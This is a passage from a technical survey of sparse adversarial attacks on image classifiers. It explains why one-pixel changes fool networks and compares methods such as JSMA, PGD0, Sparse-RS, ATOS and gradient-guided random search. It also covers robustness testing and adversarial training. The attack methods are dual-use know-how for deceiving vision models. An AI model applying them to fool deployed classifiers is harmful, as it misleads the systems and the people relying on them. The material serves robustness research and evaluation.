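where g is the gradient of the margin at that pixel and r is the part of the change that the gradient misses. The attack succeeds when the total is negative. With g no larger than average, one pixel can't do much through the middle term. Success therefore requires a small margin to begin with, an unusually sensitive pixel, or a strongly negative r, which means strong non-linearity. These can also combine.

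### Small margins and similar classes

The attack turns cats into dogs far more easily than into automobiles, which suggests that small margins between class scores matter. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan illustrate their single-pixel changes at p = 1 with a cat reclassified as a dog and an automobile reclassified as a truck. Such classes look alike at 32 × 32 pixels, so a network often gives them similar scores.

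Small margins would also explain why most pairs of classes are about equally vulnerable in both directions. Cat and dog share a decision boundary, the surface on which their scores are equal, and if images of both classes lie near it, either label can flip. Small margins alone don't explain the exceptions. On Network in Network, for example, the attack easily moved images out of the ship class but rarely moved others into it. Su and colleagues suggest that the region of such a class may be long and thin, which would put its images close to the boundary and make it hard to reach from other classes, but they report no distances to the boundary.

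Small margins can't be the whole explanation. Changing one pixel could move the dog picture into any of the nine other classes, each with a confidence of about 100%. For a wrong class to reach 99%, its logit must exceed that of "dog" by at least ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. So even if the margin started near zero, a one-pixel change pushed it to −4.6 or lower, and this was possible for each of the nine classes. This single picture was selected for display, so it shows that such large changes occur but not how often.

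### Moving the pixel

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, tested how much the pixel's position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 samples on LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and ResNet, a much deeper one with shortcut connections between layers. For every successful attack, they applied the same perturbation to the original image, once at a random pixel and once at one of the eight pixels adjacent to the successful one.

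| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Successful one-pixel attacks | 2,934 (59%) | 1,638 (33%) |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change at an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

The random-pixel rates are good evidence that some pixels matter much more than others. In a linear model whose weights have equal magnitudes and random signs, a given colour change has its full effect at one pixel in eight, where the signs of all three weights match the change. Moving a successful change to a random pixel should then work at least 12.5% of the time, as long as the new pixel has room for the same change. The observed rates are well below that, although the test can't distinguish a large gradient at the original pixel from a non-linear response there.

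Attacking an adjacent pixel succeeds about seven times as often as attacking a random one on LeNet and ten times as often on ResNet. Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable parts of a network are receptive fields rather than individual pixels or neurons. A unit in a convolutional layer computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the image, and neighbouring pixels fall into many of the same patches, so a change to either pixel reaches many of the same units. Vargas and Su take the nearly identical success rates for adjacent pixels on two very different networks as further support.

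The clustering is probably real, since the exhaustive search on MNIST also found that vulnerable pixels tend to be neighbours. The conclusion about receptive fields goes further than the data. Two thirds of the attacks failed after a shift of one pixel, so sharing most of a receptive field is often not enough for an attack to succeed. Vargas and Su reason that a convolution gives the same result for nearby positions, but the weights within a patch differ. Shifting a change by one pixel shifts the convolution's response by one pixel, and later layers may treat the shifted response differently.

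On the other hand, counting labels may understate how similar neighbours are. An attack that only just crosses the boundary will fail at a neighbouring pixel that has 95% of the effect. Recording the change in margin at each neighbour would measure the similarity directly. The agreement between the two networks is also weak evidence. Their difference of 1.8 percentage points is within sampling error, but two convolutional networks are a small sample, and both have the local patches that are supposed to cause the effect. Comparing them with a network that lacks such patches would be more informative.

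A pixel's saliency, the size of the gradient at that pixel, gives some indication of where to attack. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared saliency with the pixels chosen on ImageNet by their greedy attack, which changes about 200 pixels per image without using gradients. The most salient 10% of pixels contained more than 23% of the chosen ones, over twice the share expected by chance, but most of the chosen pixels were outside that group.

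Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan found fewer vulnerable pixels in STL-10, whose images are 96 × 96 pixels, than in CIFAR-10, and suggest that each pixel has less influence in a larger image. For ImageNet, they switched to random sets of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image. They also found fewer vulnerable pixels in MNIST than in CIFAR-10, even though MNIST images are smaller, probably because most of a digit image is empty background. A pixel's influence therefore seems to depend on what it depicts as well as on the size of the image.

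### Non-linearity and propagation maps

The best evidence for the linear account comes from linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst-case perturbation for this model, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks also fail under this attack, which fits the idea that they behave almost linearly near an image.

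*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tests that idea. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they apply a different linear function in each region of the input space. The paper computes exactly which regions lie along the line from an image to its adversarial counterpart. The two images lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more regions than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account. That conclusion is too strong if the account needs only approximate linearity, because a curve with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) raises a different objection, that linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples.

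Non-linearity is clearly large enough to matter for a full pixel change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that gradient-based predictions of how such changes affect the margin correlate only weakly with the true effect, and on some models negatively. However, those measurements come from images already partway through a many-pixel attack, so they don't settle how much non-linearity contributes when an attacker changes one pixel in a clean photograph.

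Vargas and Su looked inside the network for an answer. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly each learned pattern is present at each position. A propagation map compares these grids with and without the changed pixel. In the workshop version of the paper, Vargas and Su (2020) define the map for layer i as

$$PM_i = \max_k \left| FM_{i,k} - FM^{adv}_{i,k} \right|$$

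where k runs over the feature maps in the layer, and the maximum is taken separately at each position. A second version replaces the maximum with the average. (The 2019 formula lacks the absolute value, probably by mistake, since the abstract describes absolute differences.)

In a successful attack on ResNet, the difference caused by the changed pixel began as a small spot and grew from layer to layer, though its maximum sometimes fell slightly before rising again. In the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map, with values close to the largest in the original layer. The averaged map stayed at about the same strength throughout, with the difference concentrated in some of the feature maps.

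Convolutional layers inevitably spread a pixel's influence. After L layers of 3 × 3 convolutions, one pixel can affect a square 2L + 1 positions wide, so sixteen layers are enough for a central pixel to reach all of a 32 × 32 image. It is more surprising that the effect can be so strong.

A pixel's effect can spread strongly through a network without changing the classification. Vargas and Su moved the pixel so that the attack failed, and in one example the difference it made to the layers' outputs had almost vanished by the last layer. In another, the difference spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack, but confidence in the correct class fell only from 99% to 52%. In a third, the spread was similar, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. Across 1,000 trials on ResNet, 318 of them successful, the average size of the difference in each layer was about the same for successful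 and failed attacks. Successful pixels were closer to the centre of the image on average.

Propagation maps probably did not separate successful attacks from failed ones because they record the size of feature changes but not their direction. The last layer of a classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of features. A large change reduces the margin between the correct class and a wrong one only if it raises the wrong class's score relative to the correct one's. If it raises both scores equally, the label stays the same. Weighting each feature change by its effect on the margin might separate successes from failures.

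The maps also weaken the argument against accumulation. Su and colleagues showed that an attacker need not spread the perturbation over the input, but the network may still spread it across features. One changed pixel alters a great many features, and their effects can add up in the final score just as the effects of many small input changes do.

### Thin slices of a large space

Su and colleagues also interpret the attack geometrically, as a search of low-dimensional slices of the input space. A dense attack searches a small neighbourhood of the image in all 3,072 dimensions at once, whereas a one-pixel attack searches each three-dimensional slice across the full permitted range. If the attack succeeds, a decision boundary crosses at least one slice. If every one-pixel attack on an image fails, the boundaries may still be very close in directions that change several pixels at once, and three-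 or five-pixel attacks did reach many more classes.

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) argues that an attacker can change a classification by searching a slice of input space with about as many dimensions as there are classes. If the attacker freezes all but m of the input values to a piecewise linear network with m classes, the network maps m inputs to m scores. Within each linear region, the attacker can usually invert this map to find the input changes that move the scores in any desired direction. By repeating this from region to region, the attacker can steer the scores towards those of an image from another class. The same m inputs change every time, so the number of changed values never grows. One extra input helps the search get past places where it would otherwise get stuck.

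On an MNIST network with 95.72% accuracy, this method turned a 7 into any other digit by changing the same 11 pixels, but it found no examples with 10. Colour pixels have three values each, so for ten-class colour images, changing 11 values takes four pixels, and the theory doesn't cover the one-pixel case. It also puts no limit on how large the values can grow. But the method reproduces all ten scores of another image, while an untargeted attack only needs one wrong class to score highest. The theory helps explain why few-pixel attacks work, but it doesn't predict which images one pixel will fool.

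No explanation so far predicts that. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) attributes the attack's success to decision boundaries close to natural images, low resolution and high-saliency pixels, but presents these causes as background and doesn't test them. Vargas and Su propose that the changed pixel draws the network's saliency away from the object, but leave that hypothesis open. Measuring the starting margin, the gradient term and the remainder for the same set of successful and failed one-pixel attacks would show how much each contributes. The evidence so far supports uneven sensitivity most directly. It also makes small margins a good explanation for the class pairs, but how much non-linearity contributes is unknown.

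## Methods for changing a few pixels

Su and colleagues fixed the number of pixels the attack could change and measured how often it succeeded. Other researchers look for the smallest number of pixels that will fool the model on a given image. The two problems are easy to confuse, and an attack designed for one can look poor when judged on the other.

A minimum-size attack solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(x+\delta) < 0$$

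and a fixed-budget attack solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; M(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_0 \le k$$

where M is the margin and ‖δ‖₀ is the number of changed pixels. In both problems x + δ must be a valid image, with every colour value between 0 and 1.

A perfect minimum-size attack would also solve the fixed-budget problem for every k, because k pixels are enough for an image exactly when its minimum is k or less. Real attacks only find an upper bound on that minimum. Suppose the true minima for three images are 2, 4 and 11 pixels, and an attack finds solutions with 3, 7 and 11. Its average of 7 is fairly close to the true average of 5.7, but with a budget of five pixels it succeeds on only one image, while a perfect attack would succeed on two.

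The success rate is the main result of a fixed-budget attack. A minimum-size attack may change as many pixels as it needs, so even a 100% success rate is weak evidence about the model, and the pixel count matters more.

### Why both problems are hard

In a CIFAR-10 image, there are 1,024 ways to choose one pixel, about 9.3 × 10¹² ways to choose five and about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose twenty. An attacker must also choose a colour for each pixel, so exhaustive search is infeasible for all but the smallest numbers of pixels.

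The set of allowed perturbations is also non-convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it, as it does for dense perturbations under an L∞ limit. With a budget of one pixel, an attacker can turn either pixel A or pixel B white, but the average of these two perturbations turns both pixels half white and exceeds the budget. The attacker therefore can't gradually blend one change into the other and has to jump between pixels, but a gradient only describes the effect of small steps.

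### Growing a set of pixels

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, adds pixels two at a time. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed it as a targeted white-box attack. Let F_j be the model's output for class j and t the target class. The score of an input value x_i is

$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \cdot \left| \sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

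provided that raising x_i raises the target output and does not raise the sum of the others. Otherwise the score is zero.

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack adds the derivatives of two pixels and scores the pair. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 but raises the other outputs by 0.1, and another has a target derivative of −0.5 but lowers the other outputs by 6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but their combined derivatives are 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair qualifies with a high score.

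In each round, the attack turns the best pair fully white, removes it from the list of candidates and recomputes the derivatives. It stops when the model predicts the target or when it has changed about 14.5% of the pixels. Papernot and colleagues made 270,000 targeted attempts on a LeNet-style network for MNIST, and 97.10% succeeded. The successful attempts changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Turning pixels black instead worked in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

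JSMA assumes that the slope at the current image predicts what happens when a pixel changes to white. It never undoes a change, so a poor early choice stays in the result. Searching over pairs of pixels also takes a lot of computation, since an MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs and a 224 × 224 photograph has about 1.26 billion.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan replaced the derivatives with direct measurements. Their greedy local search is a black-box attack that needs the probability of the true class and the predicted label. It works as follows:

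1. Pick 10% of the pixels at random as candidates.
2. For each candidate, set that pixel to a strong test value in a copy of the image and query the model.
3. In the actual image, change the five pixels whose test values lowered the true class's probability most.
4. Stop if the label is now wrong. Otherwise take the pixels in small squares around those five as the new candidates and return to step 2, for at most 150 rounds.

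The squares keep the search near pixels that have already proved sensitive. This is sensible if vulnerable pixels cluster, as they do in the exhaustive MNIST search. (The published pseudocode sorts the candidates by descending probability of the true class, which would select the least useful pixels. The accompanying text makes clear that the attack needs the opposite order.)

On CIFAR-10, this search raised the error of a Network in Network model from 11.65% to 97.63% while changing 3.75% of the pixels, or about 38. Across the four CIFAR-10 networks, it changed an average of 31 to 38 pixels per image. The 97.63% includes images that the model already misclassified, but the search also made the model misclassify about 97% of the images it had originally classified correctly.

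The search makes no assumption about the gradient, but the change it tests in step 2 differs from the one the attack makes in step 3. Step 3 multiplies each colour value by 1.5 and wraps it around if it leaves the permitted range. On a scale from −1 to 1, for example, 0.8 becomes 1.2 and wraps around to −0.8, while 0.4 only rises to 0.6. A pixel can therefore rank high because the test changed it a lot, even if step 3 changes it only a little.

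### Pruning a dense perturbation

The L0 attack of Carlini and Wagner starts by allowing every pixel to change, then rules pixels out one by one. It first runs their L2 attack, a white-box method that finds a small perturbation spread over many pixels. For each pixel i, it then multiplies the gradient g_i at the perturbed image by the change δ_i to estimate how much that pixel contributes to the attack. It permanently resets the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original colour and runs the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels. Successive solutions are usually very similar, so each new run needs few steps. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), the process continues until so many pixels are fixed that the L2 attack fails.

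The resulting set of pixels is minimal, but not necessarily the smallest possible. Suppose changing pixel A alone would fool the model, and so would changing B and C together. If the first dense solution relies on B and C, the attack may fix A at its original value early. It then ends with B and C, neither of which it can remove, and misses the one-pixel solution.

Pruning uses the gradient to predict the effect of removing an existing change, which seems to be easier than predicting the effect of adding one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares gradient-based rankings with true effects on four robust ImageNet models. The rank correlation was 0.63 to 0.65 for removing a pixel and only 0.06 to 0.12 for adding one. Those measurements come from a different search that makes changes at full strength, so they support the general idea of pruning more than this particular attack.

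### Flattening the boundary

SparseFool (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) approximates the decision boundary near the image as flat. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as promoting sparsity through the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes.

If the boundary is flat, changing any colour value in the right direction lowers the margin at a constant rate. The smallest total change then comes from moving the value with the highest rate until it reaches the end of its range, then the next highest, and so on. This usually leaves most values unchanged. A minimum L2 perturbation instead moves every value in proportion to its rate until some of them reach their limits.

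The smallest total change can still involve more values than necessary. Suppose the margin is 0.45. Changing value A lowers it by 0.8 per unit, but A can change by at most 0.1. Changing value B lowers it by 0.5 per unit, and B can change by up to a full unit. The smallest total change that brings the margin to zero is 0.84, with A moving by 0.1 and B by 0.74. Changing B alone by slightly more than 0.9 would also work, and it alters one value instead of two.

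The method depends on the gradient more than pruning does, because it assumes the slope stays the same all the way to the boundary. If the boundary curves, the computed point may still lie on the original side, and the attack has to compute a new linear approximation and continue from there. The attack also treats colour values separately, so it doesn't directly minimize the number of pixels changed.

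### Projecting onto the pixel budget

Croce and Hein's PGD₀, also from 2019, adapts projected gradient descent to a fixed budget. In its simplest form, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_k\left(x^t - \alpha \nabla M(x^t)\right)$$

The gradient step, with step size α, may change every pixel. The projection Π_k then maps the result to the nearest valid image that differs from the original in at most k pixels.

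Although the allowed set is non-convex, this projection is easy to compute. Resetting a pixel to its original colour adds the squared length of its change to the squared distance that the projection minimises. Keeping the change adds nothing, unless the new colour lies outside the valid range and has to move back to the limit. The projection therefore keeps the changes to the k pixels where keeping the change, rather than resetting it, reduces the squared distance most. The following example has five pixels and k = 2. Pixel 3 already has a green value of 0.8, so green can rise by only 0.2.

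| Pixel | Change after the gradient step (R, G, B) | Cost of resetting | Cost of keeping | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 2 | (0.05, 0.05, −0.05) | 0.0075 | 0 | 0.0075 |
| 3 | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 4 | (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3) | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 5 | (0.1, 0.4, −0.1) | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

Pixels 4 and 5 keep their new colours, and the other three return to their original colours. Heshmati and colleagues describe PGD₀ as using a simpler rule, which keeps the pixels with the most energy (the largest squared change). Applied before the colour limits, that rule would choose pixels 3 and 4. The result would not be the nearest allowed image, because its total squared distance would be 0.4175 instead of 0.3975.

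The projection compares only the sizes of the changes, not their effects on the margin. It therefore removes the change to pixel 1, even though that pixel might matter more to the model's output than pixel 4. It also favours pixels already in the set, because their changes can build up over many steps, while the change to any other pixel starts from zero and must exceed one of theirs in a single step.

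The same 2019 paper introduced CornerSearch, a black-box attack that changes single pixels to extreme colours and then tries combinations of the most promising changes.

### Random swaps

Sparse-RS (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) is a random search that uses only the model's scores, not its gradient. The attack starts with k random pixels, and at each step it swaps some of them for others drawn at random. Each new pixel gets one of the eight colours in which red, green and blue are each 0 or 1. The attack keeps the new set only if its loss improves. It begins by swapping 80% of the pixels and reduces that share as it goes.

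The success of a blind search depends heavily on its acceptance rule. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows this with a simplified model in which 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful and the attack needs ten of them in a set of twenty. A blind search that accepts every new set would succeed in at most about one in 70 million steps. If it swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements, it needs about 300 steps on average, because it keeps every helpful pixel it finds. The calculation assumes that the helpful pixels contribute equally and independently, which makes the problem easier than it is on a real network, but it explains how a search without gradients can work at all.

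### Smooth counts and pixel masks

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, because a pixel counts as one whether it changes by 0.5 or by 0.001. σ-zero, a 2025 white-box attack by Cinà, Villani and colleagues, therefore minimizes a smooth approximation of the count.

ATOS, the attack of Heshmati and colleagues, uses the same idea. Its approximation for pixels is

$$r(\delta) = \sum_i \left(1 - e^{-\|\delta_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}\right)$$

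where δ_i contains the three colour changes of pixel i. With σ = 0.1, a change of length 0.5 counts as almost exactly 1, a change of 0.1 as 0.39 and a change of 0.01 as 0.005. The slope of this penalty nearly vanishes for large changes, so the penalty pushes small changes towards zero and leaves large ones alone.

The attack starts with a large σ, for which the function is convex and resembles the squared length, and halves σ after every 200 gradient steps. At the end it rounds the colours to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, which removes the tiny changes that remain. If the model still doesn't give an answer the attacker wants, the attack doubles the weight on misclassification and starts again. The gradient has to guide the search through a series of small steps, but the attack doesn't have to predict the effect of a full pixel jump.

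On a small CIFAR-10 network with 79.51% accuracy, ATOS fooled the model on every image it had classified correctly, changing an average of 6 pixels. PGD₀ needed 7. To make the model predict the least likely wrong class, ATOS still needed only 16. The 2016 greedy search needed about 30 pixels on other networks, probably more because the attack was limited than because the models were robust.

These experiments also show that the result depends on whether the attack penalizes changed colour values or changed pixels. When Heshmati and colleagues penalized each colour value separately, the attack changed 14 values spread over 10 pixels. When they penalized pixels, it changed 18 values in 6 pixels, because once one channel of a pixel has changed, changing the other two adds no penalty.

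On ImageNet, ATOS changed 98 pixels on average for a ResNet-152, compared with 393 for PGD₀. For a vision transformer, the paper reports that PGD₀ succeeded on every image with 170 pixels, while ATOS used 211. This contradicts the paper's claim that ATOS needs the fewest pixels in all cases except one in which a competitor failed on some images.

Sparse-PGD is a white-box attack for a fixed pixel budget that optimises the choice of pixels and their colours separately. The change at pixel i is m_i v_i, where v_i is the colour change and the mask m_i determines whether the pixel is changed. The mask is derived from a continuous score for each pixel. The attack alternates between gradient steps on the scores and on the colours, and it draws a new mask when progress stalls. A pixel can therefore be selected without first building up a large colour change, which PGD₀ requires. Unlike Sparse-RS,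 sparse-PGD accepts every step, so a misleading gradient can move it away from a good solution.

### The methods at equal budgets

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares four of these attacks at equal pixel budgets, with 10,000 steps or queries each. The table gives robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack. For sparse-PGD, the table shows the better of two variants that compute the gradient differently.

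| Model | k | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | σ-zero | PGD₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 26.7% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained to resist L2 attacks | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 26.9% | 15.1% |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 5.7% | 48.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained to resist L∞ attacks | 50 | 10.5% | 9.5% | 8.1% | 36.6% |
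| ImageNet, transformer trained to resist L∞ attacks | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 37.2% | 55.1% |

Changing ten pixels, about 1% of the image, can fool the standard CIFAR-10 network on nearly every image. No single method is the strongest everywhere, so researchers combine several in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. The comparison slightly understates the strength of Sparse-RS, because a gradient step takes about three times as much computation as a query.

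σ-zero does badly on CIFAR-10, as one might expect from a minimum-size attack on a fixed-budget test. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because on the ImageNet ResNet-50 trained to resist L∞ attacks it beats both specialists. PGD₀ falls far behind on ImageNet, where its projection has to pick 50 pixels from about 50,000.

### Making sparse changes less visible

All the attacks in this comparison may give a pixel any colour, so their changes can be as easy to spot as those of the one-pixel attack. Papernot and colleagues found that people still read digits correctly when fewer than 14.29% of the pixels had changed, and concluded that humans cannot perceive the perturbation. That conclusion does not follow, because a person can read a digit correctly and still notice white specks all over it.

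The obvious remedy is to limit the size of each change as well as the number of pixels. Croce and Hein's version of PGD₀ for this purpose uses a fixed limit. ATOS instead adds a penalty on the largest change, using a smooth approximation of the L∞ norm whose gradient falls almost entirely on the biggest values. Less visible changes need considerably more pixels, as the untargeted results of Heshmati and colleagues show:

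| Network | Pixels changed, any colour | Pixels changed, small changes | Largest change, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network | 6 | 48 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 98 | 739 | 0.019 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 211 | 459 | 0.021 |

On CIFAR-10, limiting changes to about a thirtieth of the range of pixel values multiplied the number of pixels changed by eight. In a linear model, that number would grow at least thirtyfold if the unrestricted changes all used the full range, but those changes may well have been smaller.

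With a comparable limit, PGD₀ changed 113 pixels on the CIFAR-10 network and failed on 4.7% of the images. The comparison slightly favours ATOS because its penalty holds the average change to 0.032 but allows larger changes on some images, up to a cap of about 0.06, while its competitors must stay within a fixed limit on every image. Heshmati and colleagues also judge visibility from these numbers alone, without asking people whether they could see the changes.

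### Changing pixels in groups

Group-sparse attacks concentrate the changes in a few regions. StrAttack, an early example, selects the regions with a sliding mask. Later attacks such as Homotopy, FWnucl and GSE also group their changes, but use other optimization methods. The main purpose of grouping is to show which parts of an image the model relies on. It doesn't necessarily hide a perturbation, since scattered pixels can be harder to notice than a patch.

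ATOS groups the changed pixels by penalising the number of overlapping windows that contain them, instead of the number of pixels. For CIFAR-10, the windows are 4 × 4 pixels and start at every position. A changed pixel away from the border lies in 16 windows. Changing its neighbour adds only 4 more, but changing a distant pixel adds another 16, so the penalty favours connected regions.

On the small CIFAR-10 network, the grouped attack changed 15 pixels instead of 6 and succeeded on every image, while GSE changed 29 and succeeded on 98.6%. The advantage is less clear on ImageNet. For ResNet-152, ATOS changed more pixels than GSE (666 compared with 558), but its changes were more compact, touching 998 windows of 8 × 8 pixels compared with 1,392 for GSE. For the vision transformer, the pixel and window counts for ATOS are both 860, which is almost certainly a copying error because a single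 interior pixel touches 64 such windows.

On two ImageNet models trained to resist attacks, all of the grouped perturbations were visible. The changes made by ATOS often resembled parts of the new class, such as features of a snail when the prediction changed to "snail". Heshmati and colleagues therefore present them as counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the model to make a different prediction.

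### Between sparse and dense

A perturbation that strongly changes ten pixels and very faintly changes a thousand others has a high pixel count, although a viewer would notice only the ten. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measure how concentrated a perturbation is. One of their two measures, the Hoyer measure, is

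$$S = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \|c\|_1 / \|c\|_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

where c contains the absolute sizes of the N changes. It is 1 when only one value changes and 0 when all values change equally. Turning one black CIFAR-10 pixel white scores about 0.99, and shifting every value by 8/255 scores 0.

Duhme and colleagues attacked nine architectures on four datasets under Lp-norm limits, with p between 1 and 2. Researchers usually expect p = 1, the L1 norm, to give the sparsest results. To make the attacks comparable, the team set the strength of each so that the model's accuracy fell to a third of its normal level.

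Both measures of concentration peaked near p = 1.3. For adversarially trained models, this peak was the highest point in the whole range. Smoothness, measured partly by how little a perturbation changes when blurred, levelled off at about p = 1.4. The best compromise was a p between 1.3 and 1.5, at the lower end for convolutional networks and mostly higher for transformers.

Duhme and colleagues used one algorithm for p = 1 and another for all higher values, and they attribute the surprising result near p = 1 mainly to this change. The choice of algorithm does matter, since on most models the method for p = 1 changed more pixels than the other method did at p = 1.01. But it can't explain a peak at p = 1.3, because the results for all values above 1 came from the same method.

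After adversarial training, attacks with p close to 1 had to change almost the entire image. Duhme and colleagues conclude that such training is particularly effective against sparse perturbations. Their result is weak evidence about few-pixel attacks, because an L1 limit restricts the total change and gives an attack no advantage for leaving pixels unchanged. A model can force an L1 attack to spread across the image and still fail when a few pixels change completely. For example, the CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L2 attacks kept only 5.8% robust accuracy when sparse-PGD could change 20 pixels.

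## Testing and proving robustness to few-pixel changes

A network can look robust to few-pixel changes because the attack used to test it was weak. Zhong and Liu (2024) report an extreme case in *Sparse-PGD*. A CIFAR-10 network trained on images attacked with PGD₀ kept 61.1% robust accuracy when PGD₀ could change 20 pixels, but only 4.5% under a combination of stronger attacks.

The stronger attacks also fail on different networks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares sparse-PGD, which follows the gradient, with Sparse-RS, which swaps pixels at random and keeps improvements. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse-PGD, sparse-PGD leaves 75 to 84% of images unbroken with 20 pixels, while Sparse-RS leaves 35 to 61%. On XCiT, a transformer for ImageNet, sparse-PGD is the stronger attack and breaks about 10 percentage points more of the images with 50 pixels. Testing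 each network with only the weaker attack would overstate its robustness by 10 to 40 percentage points.

### An ensemble of attacks

Zhong and Liu's Sparse-AutoAttack runs two versions of sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 steps. One version of sparse-PGD updates the colours of only the pixels it is currently changing, while the other also prepares colours for pixels it might select later.

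An image counts as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 6 out of ten and another breaks images 4 to 8. Robust accuracy is 40% under the first attack alone, 50% under the second alone, and 20% under both together. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, which saves time without changing the result.

Testing still takes a lot of computation. Each version of sparse-PGD takes the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes through the network and Sparse-RS takes 10,000, so an image that resists all three attacks takes 70,000.

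### Training against sparse attacks

Zhong and Liu also used sparse-PGD for adversarial training, in two variants. The first, sAT, trains directly on the attacked images. The second, sTRADES, uses TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the network's predictions change under attack. Because training requires a new attack for every batch of images, they limited sparse-PGD to 20 steps. Sparse-RS finds too few adversarial images in 20 steps to be useful for training. Zhong and Liu also allowed more changed pixels in training than in testing.

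| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Best network trained against dense or L1 attacks | 80.7% | 16.9% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% |

The robust accuracies in the table come from sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble that includes Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS. Sparse-PGD alone would have given at least 75% for sAT and 81% for sTRADES. Both networks evidently learned to resist changed pixels but also to mislead the attack they trained against, which is called gradient masking. Sparse-RS accounts for almost all of the ensemble's strength on these two networks.

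*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which looks for a form of this training that needs less compute, calls sparse-AutoAttack the most powerful sparse attack. But the robust accuracies measured with sparse-AutoAttack are only upper bounds, and later results show that some are much too high.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a preprint from late 2026, tries to replace the ensemble with one attack. It describes every few-pixel attack as a local search in which one rule proposes a new set of pixels and colours and another accepts or rejects it. Sparse-PGD accepts every proposal, and Sparse-RS makes its proposals without using the gradient. The new attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient to make proposals and the true loss to decide whether to accept them.

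The reason for not trusting the gradient alone is a Taylor bound. Let g be the gradient of the margin at one pixel, v the change in that pixel's colour and λ a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Part of the way to the new colour, at a fraction t of the distance, the gradient differs from g by at most λt‖v‖. Adding up these errors along the whole path gives

$$|\Delta M - g \cdot v| \le \int_0^1 \lambda t\,\|v\|^2\,dt = \frac{\lambda \|v\|^2}{2} \le \frac{3\lambda}{2}$$

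The last step holds because each of the three colour channels changes by at most 1. If the gradient predicts that the margin will fall by 0.4 and λ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.3, so the margin must fall by at least 0.1. If λ is 1, the error can be as large as 1.5, so the margin might not fall at all.

The preprint doesn't estimate λ, and many networks have gradients that jump, so the bound is more an explanation than a usable test. To measure how good the predictions are, the preprint stops searches partway through, tries adding each unused pixel in its predicted best colour, and compares the true change in margin with the predicted one. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. On sAT and sTRADES it was −0.29 and −0.13. Even the ranking of pixels was partly reversed on those two networks, which explains why sparse-PGD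 does so badly there.

The gradient is more useful for choosing a pixel's colour. If each channel is either 0 or 1, there are eight possible colours. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the colour given by the signs of the gradient was the best of the eight in 26 to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. On ImageNet the range was 15 to 23%. The gradient is also fairly useful for choosing which changed pixels to drop, at least on ImageNet.

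Each step of GRS follows from these measurements:

1. Draw some pixels to add, with a mild preference for those that the gradient favours.
2. Draw the same number to remove, with a stronger preference for those that seem to contribute least.
3. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the signs of the gradient suggest.
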